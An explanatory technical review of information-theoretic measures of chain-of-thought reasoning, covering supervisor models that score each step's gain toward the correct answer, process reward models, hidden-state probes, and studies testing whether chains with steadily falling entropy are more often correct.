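Two possible readers of a chain, the model that wrote it and a separately trained supervisor model, can differ in their uncertainty about the answer at the same prefix. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also note in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain can contain information that a practical reader fails to extract.

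### When a longer prefix cannot hurt

The rule that uncertainty falls on average also has a version for usable information, which holds if the reader can ignore the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues call this condition optional ignorance. With several inputs, it requires that a reader who receives another input can still make any prediction it could make from the earlier ones.

The proof is short. Take any rule that predicts the answer from the prefix $C_{k-1}$. By optional ignorance, the family also contains a rule that receives the longer prefix $C_k$, ignores the new step and makes the same predictions. The best rule for the longer prefix must do at least as well, so

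$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C_k) \leq H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C_{k-1})$$

Average uncertainty therefore never rises, even though the model writes every step itself. The average may stay level for most of the chain, as the table shows.

The gain from an individual chain can still be negative, because a step can make the best rule's prediction worse on a particular question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value for a single case means the predictor would have done better without the input. The paper also warns against treating an average over part of the data as usable information, because the rule was chosen for the whole dataset. The average gain over only the hardest questions, for example, could be negative.

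The result also allows the reader to use a different rule at each prefix. Training can approximate this, and Zhang and colleagues say that most neural networks satisfy optional ignorance if fine-tuning can change all their weights. Ton and colleagues fine-tuned their reader with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so Zhang and colleagues' statement doesn't cover this reader.

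A network whose weights are all fixed is a family with only one rule, so no other rule is available if that one responds badly to a new step. Most measurements of elicited answers use such a network, which is another reason their average uncertainty can rise.

Real models sometimes fail to ignore useless text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. When they extended the inputs to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Blank space could also cause errors. In one example, a model had to find $x_3$ from $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. After 25,000 spaces, it restated all three equations correctly but then concluded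 that the value of $x_2$ was unknown. On GSM8K, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.0 points but raised Gemini's by 6.2.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that the content of extra text matters more than its length when a model has to find a stated fact. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B found a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of neutral text almost every time. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy was 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But on MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, compared with 57.5% for neutral text.

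Neither study tested chains that a model wrote for itself. But long chains often contain both an abandoned result and its replacement, which is closer to Liu's harmful case than to the neutral one.

### Evidence from outside

The puzzle disappears when a model receives evidence it did not produce. Kim and colleagues distinguish a closed world, where the model has only its input and its own text, from an open one, where it can also observe results from its environment. If $o_k$ is an observation at step $k$, its gain is ordinary mutual information:

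$$I(Y; o_k \mid C_{k-1}) = H(Y \mid C_{k-1}) - H(Y \mid C_{k-1}, o_k) \geq 0$$

Suppose a model must say which of two shops is open today, and nothing in the question favours either. It consults a directory that names the right shop 90% of the time. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the model gains 0.368 nats of information about the answer. Even a reader with unlimited computing power would gain that much, because the answer can't be worked out from the question alone. As before, the formula rules out a loss on average, but not in every case.

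*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also distinguishes more computation, which makes fixed information more accessible, from a new observation, which changes the information itself. Kim and colleagues treat tool results as outside observations, but a calculator's output is a function of the numbers the model enters. If those numbers come from the question, the result adds usable information but no Shannon information, just as if the model had done the sum itself. A web search or a laboratory measurement can add both.

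Many chains of reasoning both retrieve new information and calculate with it. A model might look up two prices and then calculate the difference between them. The search results supply the missing information, and the subtraction makes it usable. If a researcher counts the search and the subtraction as one step, the measured gain combines both effects.

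## How does a separately trained model measure the gain from each step?

Any measurement of usable information depends on the reader. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ton and colleagues use a second language model, the supervisor model, as the reader. They fine-tune it to predict the correct answer from every prefix of the first model's chains. A step's gain is how much the supervisor's prediction improves once it has read that step. The aim is to find faulty steps without paying people to mark every step.

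### A theory of failed steps

The theory treats a chain as a series of states. The initial state $X_0$ holds the facts in the question, and carrying out a task $\lambda$ adds the result to the state. In one of the paper's examples, James has 3 apples, Abbey has 9 and the task is addition, so the next state holds both facts and the total of 12. A longer problem requires a series of tasks $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_T$. The function $\Lambda$ carries out each task correctly, so the correct states are $X_t = \Lambda(X_{t-1}, \lambda_t)$, and the last one contains the correct answer $Y$.

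Every task is a combination of primitive tasks, such as the basic operations of arithmetic. Ton and colleagues call a task unidentifiable if no combination of the tasks in a model's training data can produce it. A model that has learned only to add and multiply could compute $2(u + v)$, but taking a logarithm would be unidentifiable. Whether a task is identifiable can also depend on the size of the numbers, since a model may add two-digit numbers correctly but fail with ten-digit ones.

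The theory makes two assumptions:

- Independence: suppose two series of tasks are the same up to some point, where one of them takes a step that no combination of the other's tasks can reproduce. Given the last shared state, nothing later in one series carries information about anything later in the other.
- Execution: whatever the instruction, a model carries out some combination of the tasks it learned in training.

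Now suppose $\lambda_k$ is the first unidentifiable task in a chain. By the execution assumption, the model does something else at that point, so it leaves the correct path. The correct answer lies at the end of the correct path. By the independence assumption, the model's later states therefore carry no further information about it:

$$Y \perp X_j^M \mid X_{j-1}^M \quad \text{for every } j \geq k$$

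Here $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $M$ marks the states the model itself produces. From step $k$ onwards, every step has zero information gain.

In a summary for the conference, Ton and colleagues say that a step signals an error if it adds no information or lowers confidence in the correct answer. The theorem supports only the reverse inference, that an error means zero gain. A correct step can also add nothing, for instance by repeating an earlier one.

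In mathematics, every step has zero Shannon information gain, whether it is right or wrong, because the question already determines the answer. The theorem still holds, but it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The method needs a version of the theorem for usable information, in which a supervisor of limited ability gains information from correct steps but none after an unidentifiable one. That version has not been proved, so the support for it comes from the experiments.

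### From mutual information to a difference in losses

A model can estimate information gain by estimating the average correct-answer gain, which is the difference in the expected log probability of $Y$ between one state and the next. Ton and colleagues' proof that the two are equal requires each state to contain everything in the one before it. The proof replaces $p(Y \mid X_j^M)$ with $p(Y \mid X_j^M, X_{j-1}^M)$, which changes nothing if the later state includes the earlier one. Otherwise the two quantities can differ. Suppose the answer is the result of a fair coin toss, step 1 states the result, and step 2 is a remark about the weather. If the second state contains only the remark, the average correct-answer gain of step 2 is −0.693 nats, but its information gain is zero. If the second state contains both steps, both quantities are zero. The supervisor's input therefore has to include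 the question and all the steps so far.

The supervisor's cross-entropy loss at prefix $k$, written $L_k$, is the average surprisal of the correct answer under its predictions. This loss exceeds the true conditional entropy by $D_k$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the supervisor's predictions. Subtracting one loss from the next gives:

$$L_{k-1} - L_k = I(Y; S_k \mid C_{k-1}) + D_{k-1} - D_k$$

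In a mathematics problem, the mutual information is zero, so the measured gain is entirely the reduction in the supervisor's own error. The gain is negative whenever a step makes the supervisor's predictions worse on average.

*VIG* (2026), which measures how much information an image provides about each token of a model's reasoning, describes a similar problem. The true quantity cannot be negative, but estimates sometimes are, because a trained network only approximates the true distribution. The network also has to make predictions without the image, which its training did not prepare it for. A supervisor trained on prefixes of every length avoids this second source of error.

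### Training the supervisor

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take questions with known answers and have the model under study write a chain for each.
2. Cut every chain after each step, so that a chain of $n$ steps gives $n + 1$ prefixes.
3. Add a separator and the correct answer to each prefix, even if the chain itself ends in a wrong answer.
4. Fine-tune the supervisor to predict the text after the separator.
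5. On new chains, find the average log probability of the answer's tokens at each prefix, and subtract each value from the next.

If the correct answer has $m$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ and the supervisor's probabilities are $g$, the estimated gain of step $k$ in one chain is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log g(y_i \mid c_k, y_{<i}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log g(y_i \mid c_{k-1}, y_{<i})$$

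In one example in the paper, Llama-3-8B has to compute $3x + 2y$, where $x$ is 51,290 and $y$ is 90,718. The model writes 153,770 for $3x$ instead of 153,870, then 181,436 for $2y$ and 335,206 for the sum. These three steps yield four training examples, each ending with the correct answer, 335,306.

The formula divides by $m$, so it gives the gain in nats per answer token, and the total gain is $m$ times as large. *IG-Search* (2026) uses a similar quantity to reward search steps during training. It reports its results in the same unit and notes that they are not Shannon information gains. In the $3x + 2y$ experiment, the text to be predicted also includes "3x + 2y =", which is the same every time. Including those tokens in the average would make the gain look smaller.

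The method needs no labels for training but needs some for interpreting the results. To compare multiplication with addition, someone has to sort the steps by type. To flag individual errors, Ton and colleagues set a threshold and treat any step with a lower gain as wrong. They choose the best threshold using separate data with steps already known to be right or wrong.

### Two rival methods

Ton and colleagues compare the supervisor with two other ways of finding errors from final answers alone. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the model's own final answer will be correct. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, has a "completer" model finish the chain several times from each prefix and records the share of correct answers. With either method, a sharp drop in the score after a step suggests the step was wrong.

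Both methods estimate the probability that the eventual answer will be correct. If the completer is the model that wrote the chain, this probability is a martingale, so its average over all chains stays constant. The average can fall only within a selected group, such as chains that end in a wrong answer. Even in that group, if something in the question shows that the model will fail, the probability is low from the start and can drop only slightly at the mistake itself. The supervisor avoids this problem because it predicts the correct answer rather than the model's success.

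Other researchers have found further problems with Math-Shepherd's labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that a wrong step can be labeled right if the model later corrects it, and a right step can be labeled wrong if the model later makes a mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) also warns about repaired mistakes. It divides the success rate when the model continues from a prefix by the success rate when it starts from the question alone. *Athena* (2025) finds that strong completers can succeed from wrong steps while weak ones struggle even from right steps, so it keeps only the labels on which a strong and a weak completer agree.

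The choice of completer affects the comparison with the supervisor. Ton and colleagues use the model under study as its own completer because they argue that a fair test should not require a more capable model. A completer that could add reliably would usually finish $3x + 2y$ from two correct products, and its success rate would fall at the faulty sum. The supervisor gets extra training on the correct answers, so it may learn operations that the original model performs badly.

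### Four experiments

In the simplest experiment, a program takes the place of the language model. It starts with five integers and transforms them in five steps, for instance by swapping neighbours or taking running totals. Each of the program's five versions goes wrong at a different step. Four fail at random half the time, while the version that goes wrong at step 3 fails whenever one particular number exceeds 150 after step 2.

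Ton and colleagues trained a separate supervisor for each version, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In chains with wrong final answers, the gain stayed positive until the faulty step and then turned negative. For the version that fails at step 3, the outcome reward model's prediction dropped one step too early, when the number over 150 appeared. Math-Shepherd's completions failed from every starting point, so its score never dropped.

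The $3x + 2y$ experiment used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to supervise an ordinary Llama-3-8B. The ordinary model computed $3x$ correctly 80% of the time, $2y$ 98% of the time and the final sum 42% of the time. Most errors in the sum occurred when one number was large and the other small. The gain was 0.67 for $3x$, 0.24 for $2y$ and 0.027 for the sum, so the least accurate step had the lowest gain. But gain did not track accuracy in general, because $2y$ was correct more often than $3x$ and had little more than a third of its gain.

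The outcome reward model gave an average probability of 0.24 after every step. Math-Shepherd's success rate was 6.8% after $3x$, 5.9% after $2y$ and 0.07% after the sum. These averages seem to cover only chains with wrong answers, because 42% of all chains had reached the correct sum by the last of these steps. If the gains also come only from chains with wrong answers, they are not estimates of mutual information, which is an average over all chains.

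Addition did not cause every failure either. In the example with 335,206, Llama-3-8B multiplied incorrectly and then added the two products correctly. Only 1.2% of chains had a wrong intermediate step and a correct final answer. Since $3x$ was wrong in 20% of chains, at least 18.8% had both a wrong product and a wrong final answer, which is about a third of the 58% that failed.

For the GSM8K experiment, Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions and then rewrite them so that every multiplication was wrong. They selected the chains so that every chain with a wrong answer contained both multiplication and subtraction, and every chain with a correct answer contained neither. The subtraction steps were therefore correct but appeared only in chains with wrong answers. The supervisor, again GPT-2, measured a gain of 0.026 for multiplication, against 0.99 for addition, 1.05 for division and 1.06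 for subtraction. The outcome reward model gave low probabilities after both multiplication (0.024) and subtraction (0.013), so its scores did not distinguish the faulty operation from the correct one.

The supervisor's result is impressive but hard to reconcile with the theorem. In all three of the paper's sample chains, the subtraction comes after a wrong multiplication. If that order is typical, the theorem predicts no gain from subtraction, yet it had the largest gain.

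The last experiment used natural errors from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to competition problems in which people have marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the average gain was 0.168 for positive steps, −0.011 for neutral ones and 0.058 for negative ones. The outcome reward model's average probabilities were almost the same for all three, between 0.734 and 0.745.

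The table shows how well each method identified individual wrong steps.

| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step program, failing at step 3 | Supervisor | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| | Outcome reward model | 77% | 98% | 54% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $3x + 2y$ | Supervisor | 76% | 51% | 2% |
| GSM8K | Supervisor | 72% | 95% | 62% |
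| | Outcome reward model | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| PRM800K | Supervisor | 74% | 84% | 37% |
| | Outcome reward model | 69% | 55% | 18% |

The supervisor's advantage is largest where Ton and colleagues designed the errors to mislead the other methods. On PRM800K, it found more of the wrong steps than the outcome reward model did, but also flagged twice as many correct ones. Half the steps in the test set were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, the supervisor would be 65% accurate at the same thresholds and the outcome reward model 79%. The supervisor is more accurate only when more than about 40% of steps are wrong.

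### Why the gain turns negative

The theorem predicts zero gain after an unidentifiable step, but the plots for the five-step program show negative gain, mainly because they include only chains with wrong final answers.

Suppose a step states one of ten possible answers, and the supervisor has no other evidence. The step is right half the time and otherwise gives one of the nine wrong answers at random. A well-calibrated supervisor raises the stated answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers each other answer's to 0.056. The gain is +1.609 nats when the step is right and −0.588 nats when it is wrong. Averaged over all chains, the gain is +0.511 nats, but a plot of the wrong chains alone shows −0.588.

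This example also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers a model that can't do the task at all, so its output at that step never carries information about the answer. A good supervisor's predictions would not change after such a step, and the gain would be zero in every chain, including those with wrong answers. Four of the five programs get their faulty step right half the time, so the output of that step does carry information that the supervisor can use.

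The program that fails at step 3 fits the theorem more closely because its failures are predictable. When the crucial number exceeds 150, an ideal supervisor would ignore the next step and record zero gain. Ton and colleagues report negative gain for all five programs, so GPT-2 evidently did not fully learn to do this.

An error is easier to find when its gain is negative than when it is near zero, because correct but redundant steps also have a gain near zero. The method may therefore work best on occasional mistakes, although the theory is about tasks that a model cannot do.

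### Why wrong steps can still help

On PRM800K, the average gain from a wrong step was about a third of the gain from a correct one, although the theorem would predict zero. One explanation is that a wrong result can be close to the right one. For example, the sum 335,206 is wrong, but five of its six digits match the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer is 335,306, and the separately trained model starts by giving each possible digit a probability of 0.1 at every position. After seeing the wrong answer 335,206, it gives the digit written at each position a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine digits. The log probability of the correct answer rises from −13.8 to −5.0 nats, so the wrong answer produces a gain of about 1.5 nats per digit.

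A wrong step may also contain correct work, or show what form the answer will take. GPT-2 is too weak to solve most competition problems, so the gains it measures on PRM800K may largely reflect simple cues, such as a sign that the answer will be a fraction.

Failed chains also seem to keep useful information in the model's internal activations, or hidden states. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying hidden states from a chain into a second run in which the model answers directly. For almost every GSM8K question, at least one copy led to the correct answer, even if the original chain had ended in a wrong one. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% of the copies still led to the correct answer.

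This is weak evidence against the independence assumption, because the researchers had many chances to succeed on each question and hidden states also encode the question itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that most individual copies fail, with an average of 17% of states recovering the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

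A supervisor may also rely too heavily on the last number in the chain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) measured a model's accuracy when it was given longer and longer prefixes of a correct chain. Accuracy was 2% with no steps, 27% after two, 77% after four and 99% with the complete chain. But when the chain was complete, the model tended to copy the stated answer instead of following the reasoning. A supervisor trained mainly on correct chains could learn to do the same. It would then give a low score to a sound chain with a slip in its last line and a high score to a flawed chain that ended on the right number.

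### Models that backtrack

Under the theorem, no step after the first unidentifiable one can add information, so the model cannot recover. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and return to an earlier point. Ton and colleagues reply in an appendix that the theorem applies only to steps that are necessary for the solution and beyond the model's abilities. They treat a wrong turn that the model can correct as an exploratory step, which the theorem does not cover. If the model reaches state $X_t$, tries step $Z$ and then goes back, they write the path as $X_t \to Z \to X_t \to X_{t+1}$. They argue that $Z$ is independent of the answer given $X_t$, so its gain will be zero or negative, and that later steps will have positive gain once the model is back on a productive path.

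This reply defends the theorem by narrowing its scope. A model that can correct its error had the necessary abilities all along, so the theorem does not apply to that case. In practice, a reader may not know which kind of error a chain contains until the model recovers or fails to.

The notation also breaks the condition for the identity. After the detour, the text contains $X_t$ and $Z$, so the model has not returned to the state $X_t$. If the analysis drops $Z$, the later state no longer contains the earlier one, and the difference in log probability need not equal a mutual information. Strict independence would make the gain from $Z$ exactly zero, so a negative value has to come from an imperfect supervisor or from looking at selected chains.

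A dead end can be informative, and it is independent of the answer only if it rules nothing out. Suppose three answers are equally likely to a reader who cannot test them, and the model tries one and finds that it fails. The reader's entropy falls from 1.099 to 0.693 nats, a gain of 0.405 nats from a step that the model then abandons.

A return can also have positive gain without making progress. If a wrong turn lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and a retraction restores it to 0.5, the gains are −0.916 and +0.916 nats, which sum to zero.

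Ton and colleagues cite their PRM800K results as evidence that the method can handle such chains. But the dataset's labellers marked steps only up to the first incorrect one, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) explains, so the labels cannot show what happens to the gain after an error, whether or not the model recovers.

### Cost and the choice of supervisor

Ton and colleagues acknowledge that training a supervisor takes a lot of computation, and suggest that future work might give a model examples in its prompt instead. A supervisor learns from one model's chains, so they trained a new one for each experiment, and five for the five-step programs. Once trained, a supervisor only has to read each prefix and score the known answer.

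Math-Shepherd requires no such training but has to generate many completions. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the computation Math-Shepherd needs is proportional to the number of solutions times the completions per step times the steps per solution. Ten solutions of eight steps each, with ten completions per step, require 800 completions for a single question.

The measured gain depends on the supervisor's ability. As the supervisor trains on correct answers, it may learn to solve more problems from the question alone, which leaves less for the reasoning steps to add. A change in measured gain may therefore reflect the supervisor's training rather than the quality of the chain.

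*ReCEval* tested how well step-by-step gains, measured by scorers with and without fine-tuning, could detect repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant steps that researchers had inserted into short scientific arguments. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation between the scores and the presence of an error was 0.65–0.67 with fine-tuning and 0.58–0.60 without. LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, at 0.68–0.70, so a larger model could make up for the lack of fine-tuning.

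*ReCEval* also reports that, with a fine-tuned T5-large model as the scorer, 72.7% of the original human-written arguments had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35–39% of those with a useless step inserted. When the researchers added up the gains over every three consecutive steps, the share for the original arguments rose to 92.0%. By this measure, more than a quarter of good arguments contain at least one step that does not help the reader, although gains from nearby steps usually offset it.

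### Later step-reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a chain, usually so that software can choose between several candidate solutions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use an untrained model to produce the labels and then train a reward model on them. Their score is the rise in the log probability of the correct answer minus the average rise for several plausible wrong answers:

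$$r_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid q, s_i)}{p(y \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{y}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{y}_m \mid q)}$$

Here $\tilde{y}_1, \ldots, \tilde{y}_M$ are the wrong answers. As written, the formula compares the question plus one step with the question alone, so it does not measure the step's gain given the earlier steps.

Lee, Hong and Lee also trained a reward model on the first term alone, the part closest to Ton and colleagues' measure. They tested how well it ranked correct steps above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.419, worse than chance. The wrong-answer term alone scored 0.725, and the two together scored 0.765.

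A likely reason is that a step can make every plausible answer more probable. Suppose a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.04 and that of a wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.16. The correct answer gains 1.386 nats and the wrong one gains 2.079, so the combined score is −0.693. This weakens the case for using correct-answer gain to test whether a step is sound. It does not directly refute Ton and colleagues' result, because their supervisor was trained on the chains and read every earlier step. The benchmark also counts every step after the first error as wrong, even if the chain recovers.

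The combined score was about as accurate as labels based on eight completions per step, which scored 0.759. Computing it took 16% as long as producing those labels and generated 2% as many tokens.

*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trains a four-billion-parameter model to predict the information gain from each step of a web-searching agent. It defines this gain as the change in the agent's success rate, estimated by completing the task several times before and after the step. If the agent chooses its own next step, the gain averages zero by the martingale property, however useful the agent's searches are, but it can still show which of several candidate steps is best. Using the trained model to choose steps raised average accuracy by 9.3 percentage points for the agent Qwen3-32B and 4.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

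### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a larger model's hidden states. It can make predictions throughout a reasoning chain without generating text, but those predictions may rely on information that the written steps do not contain. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the final answer throughout a chain, and found that probes on layers between the middle and the end of the network worked better than probes on the last layer.

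In *Reasoning Theater*, researchers trained probes on random prefixes of reasoning chains from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes, which used the hidden state at a single token, performed near chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the prefix, succeeded. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a chain lacks information, since a different probe may find it.

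These probes predict the model's own eventual answer, whether or not it is correct. Their rising accuracy shows that the model's choice is becoming easier to predict, whereas a supervisor measures the gain toward the correct answer. The linear probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* come closer to measuring correctness, because they predict whether copying a given hidden state into a run where the model answers directly will produce the right answer. But a high score indicates that the state helps the same model, and a separate reader of the text might gain nothing from that step.

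## Are chains whose uncertainty falls at every step more often correct?

On mathematics problems, chains whose uncertainty falls at every step (monotone chains) are more often correct for most of the small models tested so far. In the largest comparisons, they were right 7 to 34 percentage points more often than other chains. But the usual test also counts a chain as monotone if the model was certain from the start and its uncertainty never fell, so much of the difference may come from easy questions rather than steady progress.

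### Averages over many chains

Xu Guo's *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* is an early comparison of correct and incorrect chains. Guo had Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o solve competition problems in seven subjects from the MATH dataset, and used a third model, Qwen3-8B, to measure uncertainty. After each step, Qwen3-8B predicted each token of the correct answer given the answer's earlier tokens, and Guo averaged the entropy of those predictions. To compare chains of different lengths, Guo stretched or compressed each entropy curve to a common number of steps, then averaged the curves of correct and incorrect chains separately.

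Average entropy fell faster and stayed lower in correct chains than in incorrect ones. In the subjects where the models did worst, the entropy of incorrect chains typically stayed flat or rose. In easier subjects it could fall, but it stayed higher than in correct chains. Incorrect chains were also longer.

These curves are averages, so they don't show whether entropy falls at every step of any one chain. Suppose one chain's entropy is 1.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0 and another's is 1.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.6. Each rises once, but their average is 1.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, which falls at every step.

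Unlike ordinary answer entropy, Guo's measure also depends on the correct answer. Suppose a chain concludes that the answer is 24, the correct answer is 36, and Qwen3-8B reads numbers digit by digit. The model may assign a high probability to 2 as the first digit, but it then has to predict what follows a 3, which the chain doesn't indicate. Entropy at the second digit could be high because the chain is wrong, even if the chain left no doubt about its own answer.

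Guo also used an untrained reader to track the average surprisal of the correct answer's tokens, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. This surprisal did not consistently separate correct from incorrect chains, and was often lower for the incorrect ones. Its fall at each step is the correct-answer gain per token, which Ton and colleagues estimate with a trained supervisor.

Individual steps are harder to judge than whole chains. Wei and colleagues measured average token entropy in solutions where people had marked the first wrong step. Across five models and four sets of problems, a randomly chosen correct step showed a larger fall in entropy than a randomly chosen first wrong step 49–53% of the time, which is about chance. Averaged over whole chains, however, token entropy ended lower in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Grünefeld and colleagues likewise predict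 correctness from the profile of token uncertainty along the chain.

### Testing one chain at a time

Zhao tested whether individual monotone chains are more often correct than other chains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one chain for each problem, averaging 4.9 steps. Zhao estimated answer entropy at each prefix from five completions, and counted a chain as monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

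In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, 221 chains were monotone and 68.8% of those were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The gap was 21.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5 to 34.3. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a larger gap, 72.3% against 37.6%. On the full benchmarks, Qwen's results were:

| Benchmark | Problems | Monotone chains | Monotone chains correct | Other chains correct |
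|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

Zhao also reports that the total drop in entropy, from the first prefix to the last, did not predict correctness in the pilot. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two orderings are unrelated, was −0.059. Correct chains had a slightly smaller average drop than incorrect ones (0.59 against 0.68 nats). Zhao concludes that the shape of the decline matters, not its size. Chains with more rises in entropy were less often correct, but among chains with at least one rise, the size of the largest seemed to make no difference.

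The pilot is a weak basis for the claim about total drop. Three further runs of 300 GSM8K problems with different random seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, all well below the pilot's 21.9. The pilot's accuracy is also hard to explain, because Qwen solved 63% of the pilot problems but 89.5% of the full test set, from which Zhao says the pilot problems were drawn at random. The full run produced about 138 wrong answers, and the pilot produced 111. Chance can't plausibly explain this, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

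Zhao suggests using monotonicity to decide which answers to trust. In the pilot, keeping only the monotone chains raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.8% and used about 1,500 tokens per problem. Zhao also tried a simpler method, which sampled three complete chains per problem and kept the same share of problems, choosing those where the chains agreed most. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.6%, and it used 831 tokens per problem.

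### A preregistered reproduction

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated the test with four models on all of GSM8K and MATH-500. Two were the models Zhao used. The others were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Cochran registered the hypotheses and success criteria before the main runs, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

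The table shows the results for all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The last column gives the rank correlation between total entropy drop and correctness.

| Model | Benchmark | Monotone chains | Accuracy gap in points (95% interval) | Total drop and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 56.3% | +9.6 (5.6 to 13.8) | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 14.6% | +27.5 (16.6 to 38.5) | +0.414 |
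| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 69.3% | +20.7 (15.0 to 26.7) | +0.030 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 30.2% | +7.5 (1.1 to 14.1) | +0.163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 51.1% | +21.9 (17.8 to 26.4) | +0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 15.7% | +21.9 (9.2 to 33.0) | +0.370 |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 1.3% | +48.9 (28.7 to 66.8) | +0.459 |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 0.6% | +10.0 (−26.1 to 78.0) | +0.379 |

The accuracy gap appeared in all three instruction-tuned models, and Qwen's gaps are close to Zhao's full-benchmark figures of 11.5 and 33.3 points. This is good evidence that monotone chains are more often correct, particularly because Cochran split the chains differently and sampled them at a higher temperature. But monotone chains can still be wrong most of the time. Mistral solved only 8.5% of the MATH-500 problems, and the reported gap implies that about 14% of its monotone chains were correct, compared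 with 6% of the others.

By contrast, only 17 of the distilled model's 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains were monotone, so the gaps in the last two rows mean little. Results from one distilled model also may not hold for other reasoning models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compare the link between entropy and correctness across several kinds of training.

The violation count predicted correctness more consistently than the monotone test did. In all eight combinations, chains with more rises in entropy were less often correct, with rank correlations from −0.108 to −0.338. The table shows the percentage of Qwen's chains that were correct.

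| Rises in entropy | Zhao, GSM8K | Zhao, MATH-500 | Cochran, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 63.7% | 88.8% |
| One | 86.4% | 43.4% | 84.2% |
| Two | 72.3% | 24.2% | 69.9% |
| Three or more | 63.9% | 9.7% | 47.1% |

Cochran also confirmed that the size of the largest rise adds little. Its correlation with correctness was between −0.144 and +0.028.

Zhao's claim that the total drop in uncertainty is nearly uncorrelated with correctness did not generalize. Cochran reproduced the near-zero correlation for Qwen on GSM8K, the only setting where Zhao reported it. Mistral on GSM8K was the only other case that met Cochran's criterion of a correlation between -0.10 and 0.10. For Qwen on MATH-500, larger drops were clearly associated with correct answers.

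The mix of easy and hard questions may explain the difference. On an easy question, a model is certain from the start, so the drop is zero and the answer is usually right. On a hard question, the drop is large if the model works out the answer and small if it stays uncertain. A small drop can therefore mean either success on an easy question or failure on a hard one, and on GSM8K, where easy questions are common, the two cases may cancel out. MATH-500 has fewer easy questions, so a small drop more often means failure. Cochran doesn't propose a mechanism but notes that the correlation tends to be higher where chains have more measured prefixes.

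### Where entropy ends

Cochran then compared the monotone test with entropy at the last measured prefix, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Benchmark | Monotone or not | Violation count | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
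| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
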